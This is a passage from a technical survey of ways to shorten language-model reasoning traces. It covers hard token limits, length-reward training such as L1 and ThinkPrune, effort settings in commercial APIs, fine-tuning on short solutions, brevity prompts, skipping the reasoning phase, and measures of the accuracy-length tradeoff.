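The instruction alone barely changed the length of the reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the model could not reliably count its own tokens. They also tried asking for a number of steps, but the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them. The forced stop worked every time. At 2,048 tokens, it removed 71% of the reasoning without reducing the number of correct answers. At 1,024 tokens, correct answers fell from eight to one.

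At both of those limits the model wrote only about 15 tokens after the cut, too few to finish solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The traces for nine questions must therefore have contained the answer, or something very close to it, by token 2,048, but almost none of them did by token 1,024.

When a hard cut removes the last few steps of a solution, the model has to do them in a handful of forward passes or guess. The cut falls on whatever comes last, which may be the useful part. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace with a 2,000-token limit in which the model spent 453 tokens on understanding the problem, went down a wrong path and ran out of tokens before it found its mistake. A person with the same limit would have skipped some of the preamble, but software that only counts tokens can't choose what to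 leave out.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, truncated the responses of several models at progressively lower token limits. Conventional Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, while s1-32B could still answer correctly with a third of its original output. Wu attributes the difference to redundancy in long traces, which is consistent with the overthinking results.

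Budget forcing also depends partly on whether the model complies. Wu, working mostly through an online interface, found that adding a request to stop was not enough and replaced the system prompt with an order to answer immediately, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept reasoning. Hou and colleagues forced early answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family by inserting the end marker and an answer heading, so control over the raw text probably matters.

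### Where "Wait" stops helping

Without intervention, s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. Inserting "Wait" once or twice raised the score to 53.3%, and inserting it four times raised it to 56.7%, with an average of about 7,320 reasoning tokens. On AIME 2025, four insertions raised the score from 26.7% to 36.7%. With four insertions, the model therefore answered two more questions out of 30 correctly on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, four insertions lowered the score slightly, from 92.6% to 92.2%.

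Muennighoff and colleagues found that the improvement flattened out after "Wait" had been inserted six times, and that blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A second version, s1.1, was fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. It scored higher before any "Wait" was added, and adding one or two did not improve its score on either AIME.

Wu found that on most problems the models used the extra tokens to repeat their answer, sometimes word for word. On a few, they switched back and forth between answers. One model first answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, changed to the right answer after the first "Wait" and returned to the wrong one after the second. A single problem raised s1-32B's accuracy at the fourth "Wait" and lowered it at the fifth. In ordinary use, nobody knows which of the alternating answers is right, so there is no good rule for when to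 stop inserting "Wait".

Wu also objects to how people interpret the increase in accuracy with length under budget forcing. Most of the increase comes from cutting traces short. Accuracy is highest when the model is not cut off, and each lower limit makes it answer a few more problems too early. The curve therefore measures how much interruption reduces the model's accuracy. It is a weaker measure of how short a good solution can be, because the model wrote each trace without planning for the limit.

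### Training the model to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to plan for it. They added a sentence such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and ran reinforcement learning with the reward

correct − α × |target − length|,

where α is 0.0003. They called the resulting model L1-Exact. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens to a 2,000-token request scores 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.7. So does a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, because this rule penalises saving tokens as heavily as wasting them.

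They then trained the model for another 120 steps with a second rule, which treats the number as a maximum:

correct × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A correct answer that uses the whole budget scores 0.5, and unused tokens raise the score. The next table applies both rules, with the same α, to four attempts at a problem with a target of 2,000 tokens. The difference from the group average is in brackets.

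| Attempt | Exact length | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 (+0.10) | 0.80 (+0.43) |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 (+0.40) | 0.50 (+0.13) |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 (+0.10) | 0.20 (−0.18) |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 (−0.60) | 0 (−0.38) |

With these numbers, a correct answer earns some reward under the maximum rule until it is 1,667 tokens over the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual slope because GRPO could not distinguish between overlong attempts if they all scored 0. Under the exact rule, even a correct answer scores below a wrong answer of exactly the target length if it misses that target by more than 3,333 tokens.

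The model kept to its budgets fairly well. On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the request, although traces that are too long and too short cancel out in this average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. Another 500 training steps lowered this error to 10%, but accuracy at the larger budgets fell slightly. Outside mathematics, the model followed its budgets less closely, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge questions, where long reasoning is of little use.

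To measure how much accuracy L1-Exact lost by following length instructions, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a comparison model from the same starting model, with the same 4,000-token context but no length instructions. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate overall, and the loss was concentrated on the hardest problems, which most need length. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it scored 24.8%, against 32.1% for the comparison model and 40.2% for the original model, which could write up to 24,000 tokens.

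With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the same starting model. L1-Max also averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% for a conventional Qwen model of the same size that used 752. This suggests that short reasoning from a model trained to reason at length is better than a conventional model's reasoning.

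Training a model to write shorter solutions seems more likely to reduce checking than to cut off the end of a solution, as a hard token limit does. In one example, L1 was asked to find a maximum in 512 tokens. It chose the right method, set it up correctly and finished within its budget, but it added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too high. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right. Words that signal checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones.

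### A limit that falls during training

ThinkPrune uses a cruder rule. The training program cuts off each attempt at a token limit before scoring it, so a correct answer that comes after the limit gets no reward. Hou and colleagues first trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. After each round, they considered only the saved versions of the model whose accuracy on older AIME exams had dropped by no more than a tenth, and continued from the one with the shortest responses.

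| Model | Average tokens | Compression ratio | Accuracy (%) | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 0.35 | 56.8 → 57.4 | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 0.57 | 65.7 → 63.2 | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 0.51 | 85.6 → 82.4 | 13,822 → 7,631 |

The averages cover four mathematics tests. The last two rows are a better guide to ThinkPrune's effect than the first, where the results look best. The first row's model, DeepScaleR, is the same DeepSeek model after another team's reinforcement learning, and its outputs were already 43% shorter and more accurate before ThinkPrune was applied. In the last two rows, token use fell by roughly half and accuracy by about three points.

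Lowering the limit in stages helped DeepScaleR, which scored 63.2% this way and 61.7% when the researchers cut it straight to 2,000 tokens, at nearly the same length. The staged approach didn't help QwQ, whose traces on AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but further shortening made accuracy fall sharply.

None of the three models kept to 2,000 tokens on hard problems when the test allowed more. QwQ averaged almost 8,000 on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a good sign, because the models can still think at length when they need to. But the reward could also explain it. If a model can't solve a problem in 2,000 tokens, all its attempts score 0, so training on that problem doesn't favor shorter answers. A customer who wants a guaranteed limit would still have to enforce it from outside the model. The pruned models performed better under an enforced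 limit. When the researchers combined pruning with an enforced limit on MATH-500, the pruned 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy as the original with half the reasoning tokens.

Truncating examples in supervised fine-tuning makes a model's reasoning longer. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut their training examples at 4,096 tokens, 74% of the examples lost their endings. The resulting model wrote an average of 20,721 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 30.0%, compared with 6,984 tokens and 50.0% for a model trained on whole examples. Few of the truncated model's training examples reached an answer, so it had little chance to learn when to stop. ThinkPrune also cuts off long attempts, but it rewards the model only for attempts that finish.

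### Effort settings in products

Commercial models increasingly let users choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. In early 2025, OpenAI's API had a "reasoning effort" setting with the values low, medium and high. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed that OpenAI claimed in its documentation only that lower effort "can" reduce the number of tokens used, and guessed that the company might simply be changing the prompt.

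OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.8% on MATH-500 at low effort and 97.9% at high effort. On AIME 2025, it scored 42.1% at low, 70.4% at medium and 80.9% at high. A customer with easy problems could therefore use the low setting with little loss of accuracy, while one with hard problems would get only about half as many correct answers as at high effort.

Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* describes five effort levels for its current models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Claude still reasons about hard problems at low effort, but less than at higher levels. Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by high, and max costs more than xhigh, "often for only a small gain".

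Earlier Claude models accepted a fixed budget of thinking tokens. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 return an error if a request sets one, and the old setting has no direct replacement. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, customers can instead set an effort level, which is soft guidance, and the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. They can also set a hard cap on total output, including both the reasoning and the answer.

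Unlike budget forcing, this cap stops the response without first prompting the model for its best guess. If the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the customer pays for the trace and gets no answer. Anthropic then advises raising the cap if the problem needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if it didn't. Customers pay the output rate for every thinking token, even when the interface shows them only a summary or nothing. They can see the number of thinking tokens afterwards, so they can find out what a setting costs on their own work.

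Effort also affects every output token, including calls to other software, and not just the chain-of-thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in programming work, higher effort leads the model to read more files, verify more and get further through a task before it checks in with the user. Lower effort therefore saves tokens partly because the reasoning is shorter and partly because the model does less work, such as when it skips running the tests. This makes effort levels a poor measure of how far text can be compressed.

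*Steering thinking* says that the system writes the effort value into the prompt. The model presumably learned in training what each value means, much as L1 learned to respond to a number. Instructions in ordinary language are less reliable. Anthropic reports that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Similarly, Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B wrote 8,033 tokens on AIME questions when they asked for a short amount of thinking and 6,109 when they gave no instruction about length.

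Naver, a South Korean company, has been more open about its training, and it used the academic L1 method almost unchanged in a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1's exact-length reward, followed by about 100 with the maximum-length reward. Naver used the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens" with five fixed values of N, from 1,024 to 16,384, instead of L1's random targets, so that the model would learn faster.

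### Letting the model choose its own budget

The argument for letting the model choose the length is that some problems need more tokens than others. Suppose that, of ten problems, nine need 1,000 tokens each and one needs 8,000. An exact budget of 8,000 tokens per problem solves all ten with 80,000 tokens. An exact budget of 1,000 per problem uses only 10,000 but fails to solve the hard one. A model that stopped as soon as it was done would solve all ten with 17,000.

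AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on its cloud service, states that letting the model decide how much to think "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed thinking budget. Amazon sells access to these models, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Aggarwal and Welleck's work on L1 comes close to a controlled comparison. L1-Exact uses the requested number of tokens on every problem, while L1-Max can finish early. They found that L1-Max matched the accuracy of the comparison model trained without length instructions, and often outperformed L1-Exact with as little as half the tokens. L1-Max had 120 extra steps of training, so the comparison is imperfect, but the size of the saving suggests that making the model reason to a fixed length on easy problems mostly wastes tokens.

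However, a model with no budget doesn't stop when it is done, as the overthinking results showed. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured the effects of both a tight budget and no budget in models trained to make decisions that can involve long calculations. The budget is the trace length at which a penalty begins during training. The developers settled on 3,072 tokens, which left about a tenth of traces unfinished at the 4,096-token cap. With a budget of 512 tokens, traces were about half as long as with 3,072, and accuracy was 52.9%. With no penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but traces were 40% longer than with 3,072 and about a third were unfinished at the cap.

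A generous limit may lengthen responses to easy problems only slightly if the model can stop early. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared several training budgets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the tightest produced the shortest responses and the lowest accuracy. Raising the budget from the paper's chosen value to 6,144 tokens slightly improved accuracy on two tests. It lengthened responses by 5% on olympiad problems but by only 0.3% on the easier MATH-500.

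*Thinking Economically* (2026) divides the budget within a single task. It adds a small component that reads the model's hidden state and predicts how difficult each reasoning step is. A formula turns that prediction into the share of the step's tokens to keep, between 0 and 1. At 0.3, a step of 200 tokens would shrink to 60. Training sets the shares by weighing accuracy against length, so a routine calculation can get fewer tokens than the step that decides the problem.

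In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), an agent works through a long task by writing code, with a fixed number of tokens for all its reasoning and code. Before each step, it must decide how many tokens the step will take and state the number in its first line. After the step, the software gives it the number of tokens used and remaining, and it plans again. This avoids the problem that made the token instructions in *s1* fail, because the agent doesn't have to count its own tokens.

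In *BOSS* (2026), a system around the model decides how to use a strict token budget for each problem. After an attempt, the system can return the current answer, have the model try again or use the remaining tokens to compare the answers it has. If the budget is 8,000 tokens and the first attempt used 3,000, the system can use the other 5,000 for a second attempt but doesn't have to. Prompts count towards the budget as well as responses, which matters because the model has to read the problem again for each new attempt. Each call to the model is capped so that the total can't exceed the budget. An attempt that ends without a readable answer counts as wrong.

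## Training and prompting models to reason concisely

Developers can also teach a model to reason briefly without a length reward or a token limit by fine-tuning it on short solutions, since fine-tuned models copy the length of their training examples. Users can try to get the same effect without training by asking for brief reasoning in the prompt.

### Learning from the model's own short solutions

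A model's own attempts are the simplest source of short solutions, because they vary in length even on the same problem. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. All five models they tested often wrote correct solutions much shorter than their own average. DeepSeekMath-7B, which already wrote the shortest solutions, wrote ones less than half its average length in 8.37% of cases.

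These short solutions are unsurprising, because a model learns from text that presents the same calculation in many ways, some terse and some chatty. Ordinary training doesn't favour the terse ones. A longer solution can contain the same arithmetic as a shorter one but also restate the question and announce every step. Fine-tuning on the shorter one makes the model more likely to write the kind of short solution it already produces occasionally.

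The basic method is to sample 16 solutions to each question, keep the shortest correct one, and fine-tune the model on the results. Choosing the shortest solution to each question, rather than the shortest solutions overall, keeps hard questions in the training data, although questions the model never answers correctly still drop out.

This shortened responses by only about 12%. Sampling more solutions helps slowly, because each doubling brings roughly the same further reduction. Munkhbat and colleagues therefore put eight short worked examples in the prompt when collecting solutions. Human-written examples shortened the solutions more than picking the shortest of 256 attempts made without examples. The examples are needed only for collecting the data, so users of the fine-tuned model don't have to include them in their prompts.

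Their strongest method samples 16 solutions using short examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16 ordinary solutions, then keeps the shortest correct one. The ordinary solutions help on hard questions, where the examples can make the model too terse to reach the answer. The table gives averages over the five models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
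|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 78.1 | 480 | 46.4 |
| Shortest of 16 own solutions | 214 | 77.1 | 433 | 47.6 |
| Shortest of 32 own solutions, half sampled with examples | 153 | 75.9 | 364 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o's solutions | 156 | 76.4 | 400 | 40.4 |
| Human solutions | 128 | 65.7 | 244 | 33.9 |

The strongest method uses about 30% fewer tokens across the two tests, with accuracy two points lower on GSM8K and one point higher on MATH-500. The trained models also cut more tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, although the problems were not labeled by difficulty.

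The evidence for using the model's own solutions comes mostly from MATH-500. GPT-4o's solutions worked about as well on GSM8K, but they lowered the score on MATH-500 by six points. Perhaps GPT-4o skips steps that a small model needs to write down, whereas the small model's own short solutions skip only steps it has already managed without writing them down.

These were conventional models that wrote a few hundred tokens, so most of the reduction came from cutting wordiness. In one example, the original model used three numbered steps to calculate that a robe takes 2 + 1 = 3 bolts of fibre, and the trained model gave the same calculation in a few plain sentences. A reasoning model that writes 8,000 tokens uses many of them for repeated checks and abandoned approaches, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how many of those tokens the same training would remove.

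### Editing a trace before training on it

A developer can shorten a long trace and train on the edited version instead of waiting for the model to write a short one. The table illustrates this with an invented problem about how many passengers are on a bus that has 4 rows of 12 seats, 9 of them empty.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Let's work through this step by step. First, we need to find the total number of seats. The bus has 4 rows with 12 seats in each row, so the total number of seats is 4 × 12 = 48. Next, we need to subtract the empty seats. There are 9 empty seats, so the number of passengers is 48 − 9 = 39. |
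| Another, shorter attempt by the same model | The bus has 4 × 12 = 48 seats. Since 9 are empty, there are 48 − 9 = 39 passengers. |
| Unimportant tokens deleted | find total number seats. bus 4 rows 12 seats total 4 × 12 = 48. subtract empty seats. 9 empty number passengers 48 − 9 = 39. |
| Rewritten by another model | The bus has 48 seats, so it has 39 passengers. |

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models on correct solutions from which the less important tokens have been deleted. A small classifier, trained on labels from GPT-4, estimates the importance of each token. The method then removes the least important tokens until a chosen fraction, between 0.5 and 1, remains. It adds that fraction after the question in the training data, so a user can later request a particular compression ratio. The deletions remove most words such as "so" and "since" but keep most numbers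 and equations, and the number of steps stays the same.

TokenSkip shortened the reasoning of the largest model it tested, Qwen2.5-14B, from 313 tokens to 181 on GSM8K, while accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%. Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy, falling from 86.2% to 78.2% at about half the original length. On MATH-500, cutting 31% of Llama's tokens lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and cutting 42% lowered it by 8.4. Part of that loss came from the test itself, which also reduced the cap on response length in proportion to the fraction of tokens the model was asked to keep. With the original cap restored, the versions trained to keep 70% to 90% of the tokens beat the unmodified model by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

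Xia and colleagues didn't test models that write long traces. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written on MATH-500, averaging 3,529 tokens, deleted half the tokens at random and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.6%. But the model had already written the whole trace, and a long trace often contains its answer several times, so a copy probably survived. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model could write such a shortened trace itself.

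In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite solutions as briefly as possible while keeping the key information. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on both versions of each solution, starting each prompt with an instruction to reason either in detail or briefly. After training, they used only the brief instruction.

Training on both long and short solutions recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on short ones alone. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% when trained only on long solutions, 31.0% when trained only on short ones, and 36.9% when trained on both, with a compression ratio of 0.43. The combined training set was also twice as large, which may account for some of the recovery. On two sets of common-sense questions, the model trained on both beat the one trained only on long solutions by about three and five points.

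The weaker result on mathematics may have to do with the steps that rewrites leave out. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the original solution includes the sum 48 + 24 = 72, and the rewrite gives only the 72. A model trained on the rewrite has to do the addition in its forward passes, without writing it down. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for much shorter rewrites, accuracy fell, and the shortest rewrites were no longer grammatical or interpretable.

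A later version of C3oT chose the compression level separately for each problem, using the shortest one at which a trained model still answered correctly at least once in three tries. It scored 40.9%, higher than training on the full solutions, at a ratio of only 0.29. Like self-training, this version fits the length of each example to what the model can solve.

### Long-to-short training at Kimi, and the overlap with reinforcement learning

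The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* report compares four ways to use a model that reasons at length to create another that answers briefly without losing much accuracy.

Model merging needs no training. It averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a conventional short-answer model. The two models must have the same architecture, and they usually come from the same original model.

A second method, shortest rejection sampling, is essentially Munkhbat and colleagues' basic recipe, with eight attempts per question. The third, preference training, uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred response is the shortest correct solution, and the rejected one is either a longer wrong answer or a correct answer at least 1.5 times as long. Unlike fine-tuning on short solutions alone, this gives the model examples of what to avoid.

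The last method is a further round of reinforcement learning with Kimi's length reward and a lower cap on response length. It gave the best accuracy for the tokens used, and the resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 using 3,272 tokens on average.

The line between self-training and reinforcement learning is thinner than this list implies, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes clear. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it is correct and within a length limit, and 0 otherwise, as in ThinkPrune. Attempts that score 0 then contribute nothing to the basic update, so

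expected update = share of attempts kept × average fine-tuning update on the kept attempts.

This pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on short correct solutions. But Munkhbat and colleagues sampled once, from the original model, while on-policy training keeps sampling from the current model and can reach solutions that the original would almost never write. GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, which fine-tuning on successes doesn't do directly.

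### Asking for brevity in the prompt

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and showed them a few handwritten examples. For a problem about lollipops, the whole chain of thought is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a token limit in the prompt. Its method, TALE, first has the model estimate how many tokens the question needs, then adds an instruction to use fewer than that number. The table compares these prompts with ordinary step-by-step prompts. Its last two rows come from tests by Munkhbat and colleagues.

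| Prompt | Model | Test | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Draft | GPT-4o | GSM8K | 205 → 44 | 95.4 → 91.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sports questions | 189 → 14 | 93.2 → 97.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 236 → 41 | 59.1 → 43.1 |
| Chain of Draft, no examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GSM8K | 249 → 74 | 90.4 → 65.5 |
| TALE | GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 318 → 77 | 81.4 → 84.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | College mathematics | 676 → 260 | 78.0 → 70.0 |
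| | o3-mini | College mathematics | 1,164 → 678 | 97.3 → 96.7 |
| "Be concise" | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 306 → 304 | 82.8 → 82.9 |
| Self-estimated limit, as in TALE | DeepSeekMath-7B | GSM8K | 182 → 409 | 80.4 → 78.5 |

Chain of Draft is best known for using as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens, but that figure comes from Claude on sports questions, where its ordinary reasoning was very wordy. GPT-4o normally wrote only 29 tokens on the same questions, and Chain of Draft roughly halved that. On GSM8K, the prompt cut token use by about four-fifths with both models but about doubled their error rates. The method also depends heavily on the examples in the prompt. Without them, Claude scored only 3.6 points higher than when it answered with no reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contained few drafts in this style.

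TALE shortened GPT-4o-mini's responses from an average of 461 tokens to 149 across six sets of mathematics problems, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Responses shrank to 32% of their original length, but the cost fell only to 41% because customers also pay for prompts.

A token limit that is too small shortens the output less than a moderate one. GPT-4o-mini normally used 258 tokens on one problem. It used 86 with a stated limit of 50, but 157 with a limit of 10. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and think the model stops following a limit it can't meet. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, estimating a limit with TALE may be unnecessary. When they asked it to answer directly, it scored 96.0% with 602 tokens, which was close to its score with TALE and took fewer tokens.

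Models specialised in mathematics hardly respond to requests for brevity. Munkhbat and colleagues wrote four prompts, none of which shortened the output of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B or DeepSeekMath-7B by more than 3% on GSM8K. The strictest prompt cut the output of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B to eight tokens and reduced its accuracy from 84.4% to 14.5%. Asking the specialised models to keep to a limit they had estimated themselves roughly doubled the output of both. Training on one kind of solution may leave a model less responsive to instructions about style. Both specialised models were able to write less, since fine-tuning them on their own short solutions shortened their responses.

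Prompts with token limits can also be used to generate training data. Han and colleagues searched for the token limit that gave the shortest correct response to each GSM8K training question, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those responses so that it no longer needed a limit in the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced its responses from 242 tokens to 140 and raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.6%. Preference training on the same data reduced responses to 150 tokens and lowered accuracy to 74.1%. These results cover only one model and one test, but they give no reason to prefer preference training, which is more complicated.

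### Skipping the reasoning phase

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) started each response with a completed reasoning section that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to its solution. They called this method NoThinking, but the name is a little misleading because the solution still contains worked steps. The method removes the long exploratory phase before the solution, with its false starts and checks.

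The researchers tested NoThinking mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where it used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than full reasoning. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, it was about as accurate as full reasoning. On competition mathematics and programming, it was less accurate with a single attempt, though the gap closed when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That measure is generous because a model that is right 40% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one correct answer in four independent attempts, but the user still has to know which answer is correct. A proof checker can identify the correct one, so this approach suits theorem proving well. With a checker, parallel NoThinking attempts beat full reasoning with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens.

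NoThinking also does well under tight limits. With 700 tokens on a set of competition problems, it scored 51.3%, against 28.9% for full reasoning cut off at the same limit. Much of this gap presumably comes from interrupting a long trace. At around 3,500 tokens, full reasoning was more accurate on a single attempt. Skipping the reasoning phase saved little on LiveCodeBench, and *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes models that resume reasoning after that phase has ended.

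Jiang and colleagues compared NoThinking with ShorterBetter and LC-R1, two models trained by reinforcement learning to be brief. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table gives accuracy in per cent at two token limits.

| Test and limit | Unmodified | NoThinking | ShorterBetter | LC-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 512 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 60.8 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, 1,024 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 60.8 | 79.0 |
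| MATH-500, 512 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 55.1 | 48.0 |
| MATH-500, 1,024 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 68.0 |
| GPQA, 512 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| GPQA, 1,024 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| LSAT, 512 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| LSAT, 1,024 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20.2 |

With a limit of 512 tokens on MATH-500, inserting one sentence worked better than either trained model, LC-R1 or ShorterBetter. At 1,024 tokens, LC-R1 was slightly ahead. ShorterBetter gained almost nothing on the mathematics tests from the higher limit, so it had probably learned to stop too early. The GPQA science questions and the LSAT, a law-school admission test, were meant to show whether the methods work outside mathematics. But guessing would score about 25% on GPQA and 20% on the LSAT, so these results mostly show that this small model can't do the questions in so few tokens.

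Whether a model should skip long reasoning depends on the question. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which long reasoning gives little or no benefit, mostly factual recall and simple queries. It lists arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that do benefit. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to make this choice itself.

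*PaceReasoner* (2026) goes further and trains a short mode with almost no reasoning. Part of its reward comes from agreement between the model's short answers and the most common answer among its long ones, so it needs no answer key. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the short mode scored 80.2% on common-sense questions with 12 reasoning tokens, and the long mode scored 79.2% with 128. On GSM8K, the short mode scored 39.1% with 19 tokens, against 93.3% with 207 for the long mode. On MATH-500, the short mode scored about half as high as the long mode. A router that sent only common-sense questions to the short mode would save about 90% of the reasoning tokens on those questions with no apparent loss of accuracy.

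### Unfamiliar tasks and readable text

Reinforcement learning with a length penalty has the best evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks. For example, HMPO training on mathematics alone also shortened responses to programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) presents the same kind of transfer as its main claim.

The evidence for fine-tuning is thinner. Munkhbat and colleagues trained for one task at a time and left broader training to future work. TokenSkip and C3oT also used training problems of the same kind as their test problems. These methods may well transfer to other kinds of problems, but the experiments don't establish that they do. Developers can add a prompt to any question, but its effect varies so much between models that they would have to test it on each one.

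Self-training produces the most readable text, because the model wrote every training example as an ordinary solution. Kimi's shortest rejection sampling and preference training share this advantage. NoThinking also produces normal sentences, as does C3oT at moderate compression. Chain of Draft produces bare equations, which are easy to follow in arithmetic but would be harder to follow in other arguments.

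TokenSkip shortens reasoning traces into fragments. Xia and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because another model can restore the full text, and they show Llama-3.1-8B doing so for a problem about three people's ages. The restored text is fluent and correct, but it contains equations, such as M = D − 5, that were not in the compressed trace. A reader who sees only the restored text can't tell which steps the original model wrote and which Llama added.

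## How far reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls

Every method of shortening reasoning lowers accuracy when developers shorten the reasoning too much. The point at which accuracy starts to fall varies with the problem and the model, and a single average may not show it.

### Measuring a saving

Plotting accuracy against length shows the tradeoff most fully. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks commercial models, ran its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at each of the model's five effort levels. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at low effort to 143.7 million at max, while the score rose from 58 to 66. Low effort therefore used 91% fewer tokens than max and scored eight points lower. Going from xhigh to max raised the score only from 65 to 66, while the cost per task rose from $2.72 to $3.76.

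Accuracy at a fixed budget is one point on such a curve. It is the right measure for a customer with a hard cap, but methods can rank differently at different budgets, as NoThinking and LC-R1 did on MATH-500.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, proposed a score that covers a whole range of budgets. Overthinking-Adjusted Accuracy (OAA) at a budget of *t* tokens is

OAA(*t*) = questions answered correctly with fewer than *t* thinking tokens / all questions.

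They average this over every *t* from 0 to a chosen maximum, which gives the area under the OAA curve. Each correct answer contributes 1 − tokens / maximum, or 0 if its trace is longer than the maximum, and wrong answers contribute 0. The table shows this calculation for four questions with a maximum of 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Thinking tokens | Counts towards OAA(500) | Contribution to the area |
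|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Correct | 600 | No | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 300 | No | 0 |
| Correct | 1,500 | No | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%, OAA(500) is 25%, and the area is 1.2 / 4 = 30%. If training halved the length of every trace without changing any answers, the area would rise to 46%.

Aggarwal and colleagues applied the score to easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of them correctly but used an average of 1,588 thinking tokens, so it scored only 16.3%. With thinking off, it answered 95.9% correctly and scored 95.8%.

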